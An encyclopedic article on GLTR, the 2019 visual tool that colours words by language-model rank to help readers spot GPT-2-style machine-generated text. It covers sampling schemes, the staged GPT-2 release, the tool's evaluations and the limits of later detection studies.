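# GLTR, the 2019 Harvard and MIT-IBM tool for detecting machine-generated text

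## Language models, GPT-2 and the need for a detector in early 2019

GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room, pronounced "glitter") is a free web tool that colours each word of a text by how likely a language model rates it, so that a reader can judge whether a person or a machine wrote it. Sebastian Gehrmann and Alexander Rush of Harvard University and Hendrik Strobelt of IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab had it online by 8 March 2019, about three weeks after OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2. They presented it that summer in Florence at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

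### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that, given the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is the unit the model predicts, a word or a piece of a word, and the model chooses among tens of thousands of them. To write, the program picks one token, adds it to the text, computes a fresh set of probabilities for the longer text and picks again, until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

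P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The same calculation works on text that the model did not write. Anyone can run a finished article through a language model and read off the probability it assigns to each token in the article. A model used this way is a detection model, and it need not be the model that wrote the text.

Besides the probability itself, two other quantities matter for GLTR. Take a prompt from *CTRL* (2019), a paper on a language model from the software company Salesforce, which asks for the capital of Australia. A well-trained model gives most of the probability to Canberra and a little to other Australian cities. Suppose the figures are 0.90 for Canberra, 0.05 for Sydney, 0.03 for Melbourne and 0.02 for Perth (invented numbers, for illustration). A token's rank is its place in this list, so Canberra has rank 1 and Sydney rank 2. Entropy measures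 how uncertain the model is about the next token before seeing it:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

where the sum runs over all tokens w. With logarithms to base 2, the four cities give an entropy of about 0.62 bits. Had each city a probability of 0.25, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four options. Probability and rank describe the token that came, while entropy describes the position just before it came. Rank also throws away the size of the gaps: a token at rank 2 may have had a probability of 0.45 or of 0.05.

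### Sampling schemes

A generator needs a rule, called a sampling scheme, for picking each token from the model's probabilities.

The simplest scheme, greedy decoding, always takes the token at rank 1. At the other extreme, unrestricted (or "pure") sampling draws tokens at random using the model's unmodified probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.02 comes up about once in fifty draws.

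Temperature lies between the two. The model first computes a raw score xᵢ for every token, and the generator divides the scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. Lowering T below 1 shifts probability toward the likely tokens, and sampling becomes greedy as T approaches zero. At T = 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

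Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws among them. A fixed k suits some positions badly, because a small k makes the text bland where dozens of words would fit, and a large k allows wrong words where only one fits. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed nucleus sampling (or top-p) instead, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the set in the example above would contain only Canberra, whereas a set of four cities at 0.25 each would include all four.

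The repetition penalty counters the tendency of greedy decoding to fall into loops, which occurs because, as Holtzman and colleagues found, each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable. *CTRL* introduced a penalty that divides the score of every token already generated by a factor θ. A θ of about 1.2 gives a good balance under greedy decoding. *LZ Penalty* (2025) describes a sampler with temperature, top-k, top-p and some repetition penalty as the industry standard, though recent chat models largely don't use the penalty.

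### Why the generators of 2019 favoured likely tokens

Unrestricted sampling follows the model's probabilities most faithfully, but in 2019 it produced poor text. Holtzman and colleagues showed this with a version of GPT-2 that had 762 million parameters (the numbers set during training). They had it generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, continuing the openings of web documents under different schemes for choosing tokens, and compared the results with human writing. Their measures included perplexity, which is roughly how many equally likely tokens the model was in effect choosing among, on average, at each point in the text. Lower perplexity means the words were more likely under the model. They also measured the share of passages that ended in a repetition loop.

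| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top-k (k = 40) with temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k (k = 40) | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Text from unrestricted sampling rarely looped, but it was far less likely than human text and often incoherent. One passage about stranded whales mentioned a "umidauda", apparently a species of bird. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together are drawn fairly often. The model's estimates for these tokens are unreliable, and the text seldom recovers after one bad draw.

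Developers therefore cut the tail off or shrank it, which made the output more fluent but also made its words more probable than the ones people use. With k = 40, the output's perplexity was little more than half that of human text. People do not write the most probable text, and Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a property of language itself, because speakers avoid stating the obvious.

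GLTR exploits this gap. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) assume in *GLTR* that most systems draw from the top of the distribution to sound natural, and they concede that this assumption is central to their method. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman's group proposed in April 2019, a month after GLTR went online, comes close to human perplexity in the table. A detector that looked only at average likelihood would therefore have difficulty telling its output from human writing, although a nucleus sampler still never picks the very unlikely tokens that people sometimes do.

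### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. The best-known sample was a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI had picked its samples by hand and acknowledged that the model repeated itself, changed topic without reason and sometimes wrote of fires burning under water. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. The samples that alarmed people came from top-k sampling, which favours likely words.

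OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model because it feared people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive or faked posts on social media. It instead released a much smaller version, whose size it gave as 117 million parameters and later as 124 million. OpenAI knew that other laboratories could reproduce the work, but hoped delaying the full release would give researchers time to discuss the consequences. Some thought the danger was exaggerated. Anima Anandkumar, who taught at Caltech and led machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, saw no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared.

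OpenAI released the larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May 2019, 774 million in August and finally the full 1.5 billion (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). The last release came on 5 November 2019 (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019), when OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

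In those nine months, OpenAI and its partners gathered evidence on whether a detector was needed. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University showed readers GPT-2 articles that a person had selected. According to OpenAI's August update, 72% of one group judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, so unaided readers were poor protection against generated text.

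Software did better, though how much better depended on the sampling scheme. In May OpenAI published a large collection of GPT-2 outputs, with and without top-k truncation, for others to study. Solaiman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate such outputs from web text using only the frequencies of words and word pairs. For the full-size model, it was right 74% of the time under unrestricted sampling and 93% of the time with k = 40, where guessing would give 50%. Truncation made the text more fluent but also easier to detect. In August OpenAI estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more, with very few false alarms. By November it had a stronger detector with a detection rate of about 95%, which it still thought too low for use on its own.

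### Earlier detection work and the launch of GLTR

People worried about machine-written text before GPT-2. Gehrmann and colleagues cite fake comments that a simple generation system had produced in bulk to oppose net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. They also raise the prospect of false articles and misleading reviews. On the tool's website, Strobelt and Gehrmann warn of fake reviews, comments and news articles meant to sway public opinion.

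Researchers had been trying to detect machine-generated text since at least 2008. The GLTR paper cites studies that compared it with human text by the frequency of word sequences, by rare word pairs or by perplexity. It also cites a 2016 study by Dirk Hovy in which a simple statistical classifier spotted generated product reviews more often than human judges did. In 2008 Thomas Lavergne and colleagues proposed using the entropy of a model's predictions to detect fake text, but their result was the opposite of GLTR's, which associates generated text with low entropy. Gehrmann and colleagues attribute the difference to improvements in language models since then.

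Strobelt described the same change in *Visual forensics to detect fake text*, a news article from Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences. He said machine-generated text used to be recognizable by its mistakes, but was now recognizable by its "highly probable (and somewhat boring) words". Gehrmann was then a doctoral candidate at the school, Rush was an associate in computer science there, and Strobelt was a researcher at IBM. The project joined Rush and Gehrmann's group, HarvardNLP, with the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, run jointly by MIT and IBM. Gehrmann later worked on large language models at Google and then led responsible AI at Bloomberg, according to Constellation Research's *Sebastian Gehrmann*.

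The GLTR site was online by 8 March 2019, though no source gives the exact day of its launch. On that date, O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2019) listed the site, and a blog post, AI Weirdness' *It takes a bot to know one* (2019), described trying it out and presented it as a response to GPT-2. The code came later. Ecosyste.ms' *Giant Language Model Test Room*, a catalogue entry for the software, dates the repository to 11 April 2019 and lists the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

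In March 2019, only the smallest version of GPT-2 was public, so GLTR's developers used it to detect text from the much larger, unreleased version. They assumed that two models of the same kind would assign similar enough probabilities to words for this to work.

### How researchers score detectors

With GLTR, a human reader judges whether a text is machine-written. An automatic detector instead gives each text a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that score above the threshold. For an automatic version of GLTR, *Who Writes What* (2025) lists false positive rates of 99.3% at a threshold of 0.5, 21.0% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. Because the rate varies so much with the threshold, *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark for detectors, sets each detector's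 threshold to give a false positive rate of 5%, or fifty in every thousand human-written texts. It then compares the shares of machine text that the detectors catch.

Another common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. *Glimpse* (2024) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, a detector can have a respectable AUC and still catch few machine texts at the low false positive rates that matter in practice.

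## How GLTR marks a text, and how it was tested in 2019

GLTR's core assumption is that text generators favour likely words more than people do. Gehrmann and colleagues apply this assumption to greedy decoding, top-k sampling, low-temperature sampling and beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and keeps the most probable. They even apply it to programs that fill in templates.

Human and machine-generated text differ in their proportion of unlikely words, since most of the words people choose are likely too. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news through five open language models. The median rank of a human-chosen token was 1 or 2, but the mean was between 50 and 155 because a minority of tokens ranked very low. On average, 18% of the tokens fell outside the model's top 10 and 8%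 outside its top 50. Top-k sampling with k = 10 could not have produced that 18%. In a separate analysis with GPT-2, the excluded tokens were disproportionately content words, which carry meaning. Strobelt and Gehrmann had noticed something similar in 2019, when they found that GLTR almost always marked the informative parts of a text in its colours for unlikely words.

### The three tests

GLTR runs a text through a detection model and computes three quantities at each position i. Here, x̂ᵢ is the token at position i and p denotes the model's probabilities.

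- **Test 1, probability:** p(Xᵢ = x̂ᵢ | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁)
- **Test 2, rank:** the rank of x̂ᵢ under p(Xᵢ | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁)
- **Test 3, entropy:** −Σ p(Xᵢ = w | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁) log p(Xᵢ = w | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁), summed over all tokens w

Tests 1 and 2 check whether the token came from the top of the detection model's list of predicted tokens. Test 3 uses only the preceding text, and checks whether it is so familiar to the model that the prediction of the next token is overconfident.

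The following example is invented. Suppose a text begins "She put the kettle on the", and the model considers only five next words.

| Next word | Probability | Rank | Ratio to the top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| hob | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| table | 0.125 | 3 | 0.25 |
| counter | 0.0625 | 4 (tied) | 0.125 |
| floor | 0.0625 | 4 (tied) | 0.125 |

If the next word is "table", its probability is 0.125, its rank is 3 and its ratio to the top word is 0.25. The entropy, with logarithms to base 2, is

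H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.0625 × 4 + 0.0625 × 4 = 1.875 bits

If the next word were "stove", its probability would be 0.5 and its rank and ratio would both be 1, but the entropy would still be 1.875 bits. GLTR's display uses the ratio, which is a variant of Test 1. The ratio helps where many words would fit, because even a word with a probability of only 0.02 has a ratio of 1 if no other word is more likely.

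### The overlay, the histograms and the pop-up

The main feature of GLTR is a coloured overlay on the text, based on Test 2. It sorts tokens into four rank buckets:

| Rank | Colour |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | Green |
| 11–100 | Yellow |
| 101–1,000 | Red |
| Beyond 1,000 | Purple |

Users can change these thresholds or switch to a second overlay, which colours each word by the ratio of its probability to the top word's. Purple covers every word ranked 1,001 or lower. According to Harvard Gazette's *Visual forensics that can detect fake text*, purple means that the model would not have predicted the word at all, but this is too strong because GPT-2 gives some probability to every one of its roughly 50,000 tokens. Green is also a broad category. It would include all five words in the kettle example, even "floor", to which the model gives a probability of only one in sixteen.

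When the user hovers over a word, a pop-up shows the word's rank and probability, along with the model's five most likely predictions and their probabilities. For a purple word, the user can see what the model predicted instead and whether the word is a name, a technical term or a mistake.

Three histograms above the text summarize the whole passage. The first counts the tokens in each rank bucket. The second shows the ratio of each token's probability to that of the top prediction, which the demo page by Strobelt, Gehrmann and Rush labels "Frac(p)". The third shows the entropies of the predictions. The demo page computes these over only the ten most likely predictions at each position, whereas the formula for Test 3 uses all tokens. With ten options, entropy cannot exceed about 3.32 bits. At a position where a thousand words fit equally well, the full entropy would be almost 10 bits, so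 the histogram understates the uncertainty at positions where many words could fit.

To see how a reader would use the first histogram, take two invented texts of 100 tokens each:

| | Green | Yellow | Red | Purple | Outside the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Text B | 70 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Both texts are mostly green, so the red and purple words are more useful for telling them apart. Text B has 12 of these words and Text A has 5, so Text A is more likely to be machine-generated. The evidence is modest because, if tokens were independent, chance alone would typically shift such counts by two or three between passages. The same proportions in a text of 1,000 tokens would be much more convincing.

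The counts also depend on the kind of writing, so a reader needs a baseline to compare them with. Garcés Arias and colleagues measured the share of human-chosen tokens outside the top 10 at about 16% for news and 20% for Wikipedia. Red and purple words don't prove that a person wrote a text, since unrestricted sampling also produces them. The survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) notes that GLTR flags machine text easily but gives little confidence that a text is not machine-made.

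The developers illustrated the tool with several texts. The continuation of OpenAI's unicorn story contained no purple words and very few red ones, while a *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract contained many more. The abstract was about predicting the outcomes of CRISPR gene editing, and the developers checked with its first author that a human had written it. In a computer-written *Washington Post* sports report, nearly everything except the names of players and teams was green or yellow.

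In another of their examples, GPT-2 scored text that it had generated by top-k sampling with k = 40, and every word was green or yellow. This result was guaranteed, because no token can rank below 40th when the same model writes and scores a text with the same preceding words. The unicorn story is a better test, because the full-size GPT-2 wrote it and the much smaller public version scored it.

### Reading with GPT-2 and with BERT

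GLTR can use different detection models, and its developers provided two. One, the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, predicts each word only from the words before it. It therefore has little context for the opening words of a text, which can look unlikely whether a person or a machine wrote them.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. GLTR therefore hides each word in turn and asks BERT to predict it from the 30 words before it and the 30 after it:

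p(Xᵢ | Xᵢ₋₃₀, …, Xᵢ₋₁, Xᵢ₊₁, …, Xᵢ₊₃₀)

BERT can take in up to 512 tokens at once, but Gehrmann and colleagues saw only minor differences when they used the longer context. The published code uses GPT-2 by default, according to the copy of its instructions at Ecosyste.ms. BERT runs as a separate server without the demo texts, and programmers can add their own models.

The choice of model changes the colours. Garcés Arias and colleagues scored one news passage from January 2026 with two models, neither of which could have seen it in training. They found that 24.6% of its tokens fell outside the top 10 with the full-size GPT-2, compared with 14.8% with Qwen2-7B, a newer and larger model. Bucket counts are therefore comparable only when they come from the same detection model.

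### The automatic test

Gehrmann and colleagues first checked whether the statistics could separate human from machine text without a human reader. They collected 50 articles from each of six sources. The three machine sources were the full-size GPT-2 sampled at a temperature of 0.7, the same model with top-k sampling at k = 40, and Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s system for reporting local sports and elections. The three human sources were children's books, *New York Times* articles, and abstracts from *Nature* and *Science*.

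As Poynter (2016) reported, Heliograf writes its briefs from data and language templates. It is not a language model, so including it tested whether stock phrases look as predictable as sampled text.

The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs its inputs to produce a probability. The researchers trained it on two human and two machine sources and tested it on the remaining one of each, so the test sources were never included in its training data. They repeated this for all nine combinations, each with 200 training articles and 100 test articles. Their baseline was a "bag of words", which records the words in a text but ignores their order.

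| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.63 ± 0.11 |
| Average probability, GPT-2 | 0.71 ± 0.25 |
| Rank buckets, GPT-2 | 0.87 ± 0.07 |
| Average probability, BERT | 0.70 ± 0.27 |
| Rank buckets, BERT | 0.85 ± 0.09 |

The rank buckets had the highest AUC and the steadiest results. The spread for average probability is so wide that an AUC one spread below the mean is worse than guessing. BERT did almost as well as GPT-2, although it generated none of the texts and works quite differently. Gehrmann and colleagues gave no AUC for Test 3, so its value for detection on its own is unknown.

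Words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions were 2.41 times as frequent in human texts as in generated ones. With BERT's predictions, the ratio was 1.67. In the classifier, words outside the top 100 were strong evidence of human writing (odds ratio 5.32), while top-ranked words were evidence of machine generation (odds ratio 0.09). The GLTR paper describes the classifier's four buckets as the colours of the overlay, but the overlay marks all of the top ten words green and does not separate out the top-ranked one. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) describes the buckets as rank 1, ranks 2–5, ranks 6–100 and everything beyond 100, which would fit the reported odds ratios better.

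Gehrmann and colleagues also suspected that people use words the model ranks as unlikely even where entropy is low, meaning the model is confident about the next word. Sampling schemes avoid such words there. A comparison of *New York Times* articles with GPT-2 text supported this suspicion. The human writers used unlikely words more often at every level of entropy.

The main weakness of the automatic test is that the human and machine texts differed in genre. Scientific abstracts contain many unusual terms, so a classifier may partly be separating abstracts from web prose. Ippolito and colleagues compared text from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with human-written web pages like those in its training data. Their logistic regression on GLTR's four buckets had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.56, depending on the sampling scheme. They attribute the gap between this result and the original test's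 to the choice of human texts.

Genre is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Ippolito and colleagues computed the ranks with the same model that had generated the texts, so hardly any token in their top-k samples (k = 40) should have ranked beyond 100, whereas a human passage of 192 tokens should contain several such tokens. Counting them should have separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly, but the AUC in this setting was 0.52, which may point to a problem in how they calculated or used the ranks. It is therefore uncertain from these two studies how well the rank buckets work on texts of matching genre, though 0.87 is probably too high as a general estimate for the generators of 2019.

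### The student study

GLTR was meant for human readers, so Gehrmann and colleagues also tested it with 35 volunteers from a university class on natural language processing. The students judged five texts without the overlay, received a brief tutorial with one example, and then judged five more texts with the overlay. They had a 90-second time limit. Each set contained two GPT-2 texts generated at a temperature of 0.7, one Heliograf text and two texts from the *New York Times*. The researchers randomly assigned texts to the two rounds for each student, so that an easier set could not explain an improvement.

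The students' accuracy rose from 54.2% without the overlay to 72.3% with it. Each of the 35 students judged five texts per round, so together they gave about 95 correct answers out of 175 without the overlay and about 127 with it. The gain remained statistically significant (p < 0.001) when the researchers controlled for whether students were native speakers and how difficult they found the task.

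Three of the five texts in each round were machine-written, so a student who answered "fake" every time would have scored 60%. The unaided students scored lower than that, though Gehrmann and colleagues describe their result as barely above chance. With the overlay, the students scored about 12 points above the 60% baseline.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the overlay. Every student used it in the second round, after practising on five texts and seeing a tutorial, so the study cannot separate the overlay's effect from those of practice and instruction. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, acknowledge the same difficulty in a later study with a before-and-after design. A control group that received the tutorial but no overlay would have helped, as would giving half the students the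 overlay first.

Practice and instruction may matter a great deal. Ippolito and colleagues walked university students through ten examples, then had them judge passages, half written by people and half by machines. The students reached 71.4% accuracy on the longest passages without an overlay, while untrained crowd workers stayed at around 50%. These results are not directly comparable with GLTR's because the texts and the mix of human and machine writing were different, but they show that people can reach a similar accuracy with examples alone.

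The study measured accuracy over all texts, real and fake, and the students had received the tutorial. But in the abstract of their paper, Gehrmann and colleagues write that GLTR raised the "detection-rate of fake text" from 54% to 72%, "without any prior training". The Harvard Gazette also mistook accuracy for the detection rate when it wrote that the students identified 72% of AI-generated text with the overlay. The 2020 survey correctly reported the figure as accuracy.

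An accuracy of 72.3% is compatible with very different error patterns. The students could have reached it by recognizing every real article and catching only about 54% of the fakes, or by catching every fake and mistaking about 69% of the real articles for fakes. The study therefore does not establish a false positive rate for readers who use GLTR.

Without the overlay, the students trusted Heliograf's articles more often than GPT-2's (68.6% against 51.4%). These trust rates do not reconcile with the accuracy figures and are best read separately. After the second round, 42.1% of the students said the interface had made them more accurate, and 37.1% said it had helped them find fakes faster. Such impressions are weak evidence that a tool helps. In the 2024 study, Schoenegger and colleagues asked 36 participants to predict a detector's verdicts before and after seeing explanations that highlighted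 influential words. Participants rated a method called LIME highest, but their accuracy with it fell from 74.1% to 64.4%.

The overlay did prompt the students to think about how machine text differs from human writing. In the unicorn story, they noticed that GPT-2 kept repeating the name Pérez and never switched to "he", where a human writer would have varied the wording. They also noticed that Heliograf kept using the same sentence pattern. GLTR does not directly measure either kind of repetition, and Gehrmann and colleagues suggested that later detectors could analyse sentence structure as well.

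## Public use and the first signs of limits, 2019 to 2022

### Visitors, press coverage and documented use

In their first month online, GLTR's demo had 30,000 page views and the introduction on its website had 21,000. Gehrmann and colleagues report that many news sites and policy researchers contacted them to discuss the ethics of text generation, and that the discussions helped them refine their public examples. The paper received a best-demo nomination at ACL.

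Press coverage came mainly in March and July 2019. On 8 March, Boing Boing's *A machine-learning system that guesses whether text was produced by machine-learning systems* suggested building GLTR into a web browser so readers could switch it on for a suspicious page. MIT Technology Review's *An AI for generating fake news could also help detect it* followed on 12 March. More articles appeared around the ACL conference in July. MIT News also lists an undated piece in *Fast Company*.

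For *Digital Turncoat*, a Futurism reporter entered a sentence from his own article about GPT-2 into GLTR and concluded that his acronyms and hyphens had shown that a human wrote it. For *This AI tool is smart enough to spot AI-generated articles and tweets* (2019), a reporter at The Next Web entered several texts from Talk to Transformer, a public website that generated text with GPT-2, and GLTR colored all of them mostly green and yellow.

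These reporters already knew where their texts came from. There is little public record of a journalist, teacher or investigator using GLTR to determine the origin of a doubtful text. The abstract of the GLTR paper describes the tool as "widely used to detect generated outputs", but page views don't measure how many texts visitors checked. *DeepTrust* (2022), a paper on explaining extreme price movements in financial markets, calls GLTR a common visual aid for expert evaluators but gives no examples. One of the few documented uses outside research was artistic, an "improper creative application" that Bilyk presented in the essay *Fake N(y)ooz Killah*. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, an MIT Technology Review article copied at downes.ca still named GLTR as a tool that could help people learn to spot machine-written text.

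### The limits its developers stated

On the tool's website, Strobelt and Gehrmann wrote that GLTR's main weakness was its limited scale. It can help with individual texts, but it cannot automatically find abuse among thousands of reviews or posts, because a person has to look at each one. That person also needs advanced knowledge of the language to judge whether an unlikely word makes sense in context.

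A hidden prompt can also mislead the tool. Suppose someone prompts a generator with a paragraph about a beekeeper called Ottoline and publishes only the continuation. The generator gave the name a high probability because it was in the prompt. GLTR analyses the text without the prompt, so it would probably colour the first "Ottoline" red or purple, marking it as an unlikely word and therefore a sign of human writing. Later mentions would be rated as likely because the name would already have appeared in the published text. In preliminary trials, Gehrmann and colleagues found that the prompt's influence faded fairly quickly, but they wanted more thorough tests.

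GLTR's remaining limit is its assumption that generators use a simple sampling scheme. Strobelt and Gehrmann pointed out that an adversary could change the sampling settings from word to word or sentence to sentence to better imitate human writing. They speculated that this would make the text worse, because the model would have to use words it rated unlikely, and that the damage would be detectable in other ways. The paper adds that such text may be less coherent and so less likely to fool a human reader. Boing Boing had raised a similar worry about random words mixed into GPT-2's output, and also relied on human readers to notice them.

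According to this reply, an adversary can fool the colours, but text that gets past GLTR should look worse to people or leave other traces.

### Janelle Shane's trials

Janelle Shane, a researcher who writes the blog AI Weirdness, tested GLTR on several generators in March 2019. OpenAI had sent her a sample from the full-size GPT-2, a scene with Harry Potter characters, and GLTR marked it mostly green. The opening of *The Murderbot Diaries*, science fiction by a human author, had much more red and purple. Articles by Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s template system, also looked predictable. Shane suggested that GPT-2 might have been trained on many of them.

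GLTR's colours for two other machine-written texts resembled those for the human text. Both were product reviews that Shane had generated with a model Facebook had trained on Amazon reviews. One, of an *Avengers* film, praised "the evil genius Bugs Bunny" and listed about a dozen actors and characters with no connection to the film. These names may explain much of the result, since names are often unlikely words and these were in the wrong film.

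The most extreme case was a small neural network that Shane had trained to write biographies of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. Its output included "great embercrumb", "grass tricks" and "fuse effort", and GLTR's colours again pointed to a human author. Shane then turned down the network's creativity setting to make its word choices more predictable. The new text often repeated phrases such as "he was a child" and "of the city", but it looked only slightly more machine-like.

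GLTR measures how well GPT-2 predicts a text. GPT-2 learned from mostly coherent writing, so it rates many words in incoherent text as unlikely. A small network has learned far less about grammar and meaning, and its top prediction is often a word that GPT-2 ranks low. Turning down the small network's creativity setting makes it follow its own predictions more closely, but does little to bring those predictions closer to GPT-2's. Once a sentence stops making sense, GPT-2 also has little basis for predicting how it continues, so the next word is more likely to rank low too.

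MIT Technology Review concluded that a language model might detect its own output but not necessarily that of others. But Heliograf's articles also looked predictable, even though Heliograf is not a language model. The result depended on whether the text resembled GPT-2's predictions, whatever had produced it. In July, the Harvard Gazette wrote that GLTR worked best against GPT-2 but also did well against other models. Shane's trials show that there were exceptions, but she tried too few passages to establish how common they were.

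The trials partly support the developers' reply on evasion. The biographies escaped detection by GLTR, but no attentive reader would take them for competent human prose. The reviews support the reply less clearly. Shane thought the *Avengers* review not entirely plausible and the other a bit suspect, but a shopper skimming a page of reviews might not question either.

### Text that fools people and text that fools machines

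Ippolito and colleagues tested the trade-off systematically in November 2019. They generated text with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 using top-k sampling (k = 40), nucleus sampling (p = 0.96), and unrestricted sampling. For each method, they paired 250,000 generated passages with 250,000 passages of human web text. They cut the passages to ten lengths, from 2 to 192 tokens, and prepared versions with no prompt and versions with one word of human text as a prompt. They trained a separate BERT classifier on each of the 60 resulting datasets.

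They also tried simpler classifiers on the longest passages, including a bag of words and two versions of GLTR's rank counts. One version grouped the ranks into four buckets, and the other into 50 equal buckets of about 1,000 ranks each. University students judged passages from the same three schemes. They guessed after seeing the first 16 tokens, then again each time the passage doubled in length.

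The results for 192 tokens, with a one-word prompt for the classifiers, were:

| | Top-k | Nucleus | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, accuracy | 88% | 81% | 79% |
| BERT, AUC | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Bag of words, AUC | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Four rank buckets, AUC | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Fifty rank buckets, AUC | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Students, accuracy | 64% | 77% | 71% |

Top-k text was the hardest for the students to detect and the easiest for BERT. People notice contradictions, false statements and changes of topic, and top-k sampling prevents many of these errors by excluding very unlikely words. It also makes common words too frequent, which a classifier can detect but a reader doesn't notice. For example, among the first tokens generated in each passage, the 500 most common made up about 80% of the top-k choices, whereas in human text and the other two schemes it took at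 least 1,100 different tokens to reach that share.

The order of the other two schemes is less certain. The students did better on nucleus text than on unrestricted text, but they saw only 50 passages of each, and Ippolito and colleagues treat the two as equally difficult.

Longer passages were easier for both people and machines to classify. On unprompted text from nucleus and unrestricted sampling, BERT's accuracy rose from about 55% on the shortest passages to about 81% on the longest. On top-k text, it already exceeded 80% at 16 tokens.

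On two-token passages generated with top-k sampling, a prompt of one human-written word lowered the classifier's accuracy from about 90% to about 65%. Without a prompt, the first token is always one of the same 40, which the classifier can easily learn, while a human word changes which 40 are available. At 192 tokens, the prompt lowered accuracy by only about 6 percentage points. This fits Gehrmann and colleagues' impression that a prompt's influence fades, although here the classifier could see the prompt word.

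The classifiers' accuracy also depended heavily on the sampling scheme. BERT trained on top-k text was right 90.1% of the time on top-k text, but only 57.1% on nucleus text and 43.8% on unrestricted text, which is worse than guessing. Training on nucleus text gave 78% to 81% accuracy on all three. The top-k classifier probably failed on unrestricted text because top-k text has fewer unlikely words than human writing and unrestricted text has more, so a rule learned from one tends to misclassify the other. GLTR's colours have the same problem, because readers take red and purple, which mark unlikely words, as signs of a human author.

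The developers' reply on evasion is therefore partly right. People more often recognized text from sampling schemes that allow more unlikely words, and a trained classifier still found traces in it. But the students still misjudged roughly a quarter of the passages, even though they had seen examples beforehand. Nucleus sampling also admits some unlikely words in normal generation, so an evader does not need to force them into the text, as Strobelt and Gehrmann had imagined evaders would. Ippolito and colleagues doubted that GLTR's colour-coding would remain effective as generators improved.

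### From reading aid to automatic classifier

To use GLTR at scale, several researchers replaced its human reader with a classifier. Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, counted the words in each of GLTR's four colours and gave the counts to a regression model. They tested the model on Amazon and Yelp reviews, with fakes from a small GPT-2 that they had trained further on real reviews. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector wrongly flags the same share of real reviews as it misses among the fakes, and which would be 50% for random guessing.

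The GLTR counts had an equal error rate of 38.5%, compared with 23.5% for OpenAI's detector. Combining the two lowered the rate only to 22.5%. The combination did better than OpenAI's detector alone on Yelp but worse on Amazon. The generated reviews averaged 94 words, which leaves few unlikely words to count. The generator's extra training had probably also moved its predictions away from those of the detection model.

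In 2020, Al-Kadhimi and Löwenström classified reviews as human or machine-written by feeding GLTR's output to a convolutional neural network, which detects local patterns in its input. Liyanage, Buscaldi and Nazarenko describe that work in *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) and call GLTR a major milestone in automatic detection.

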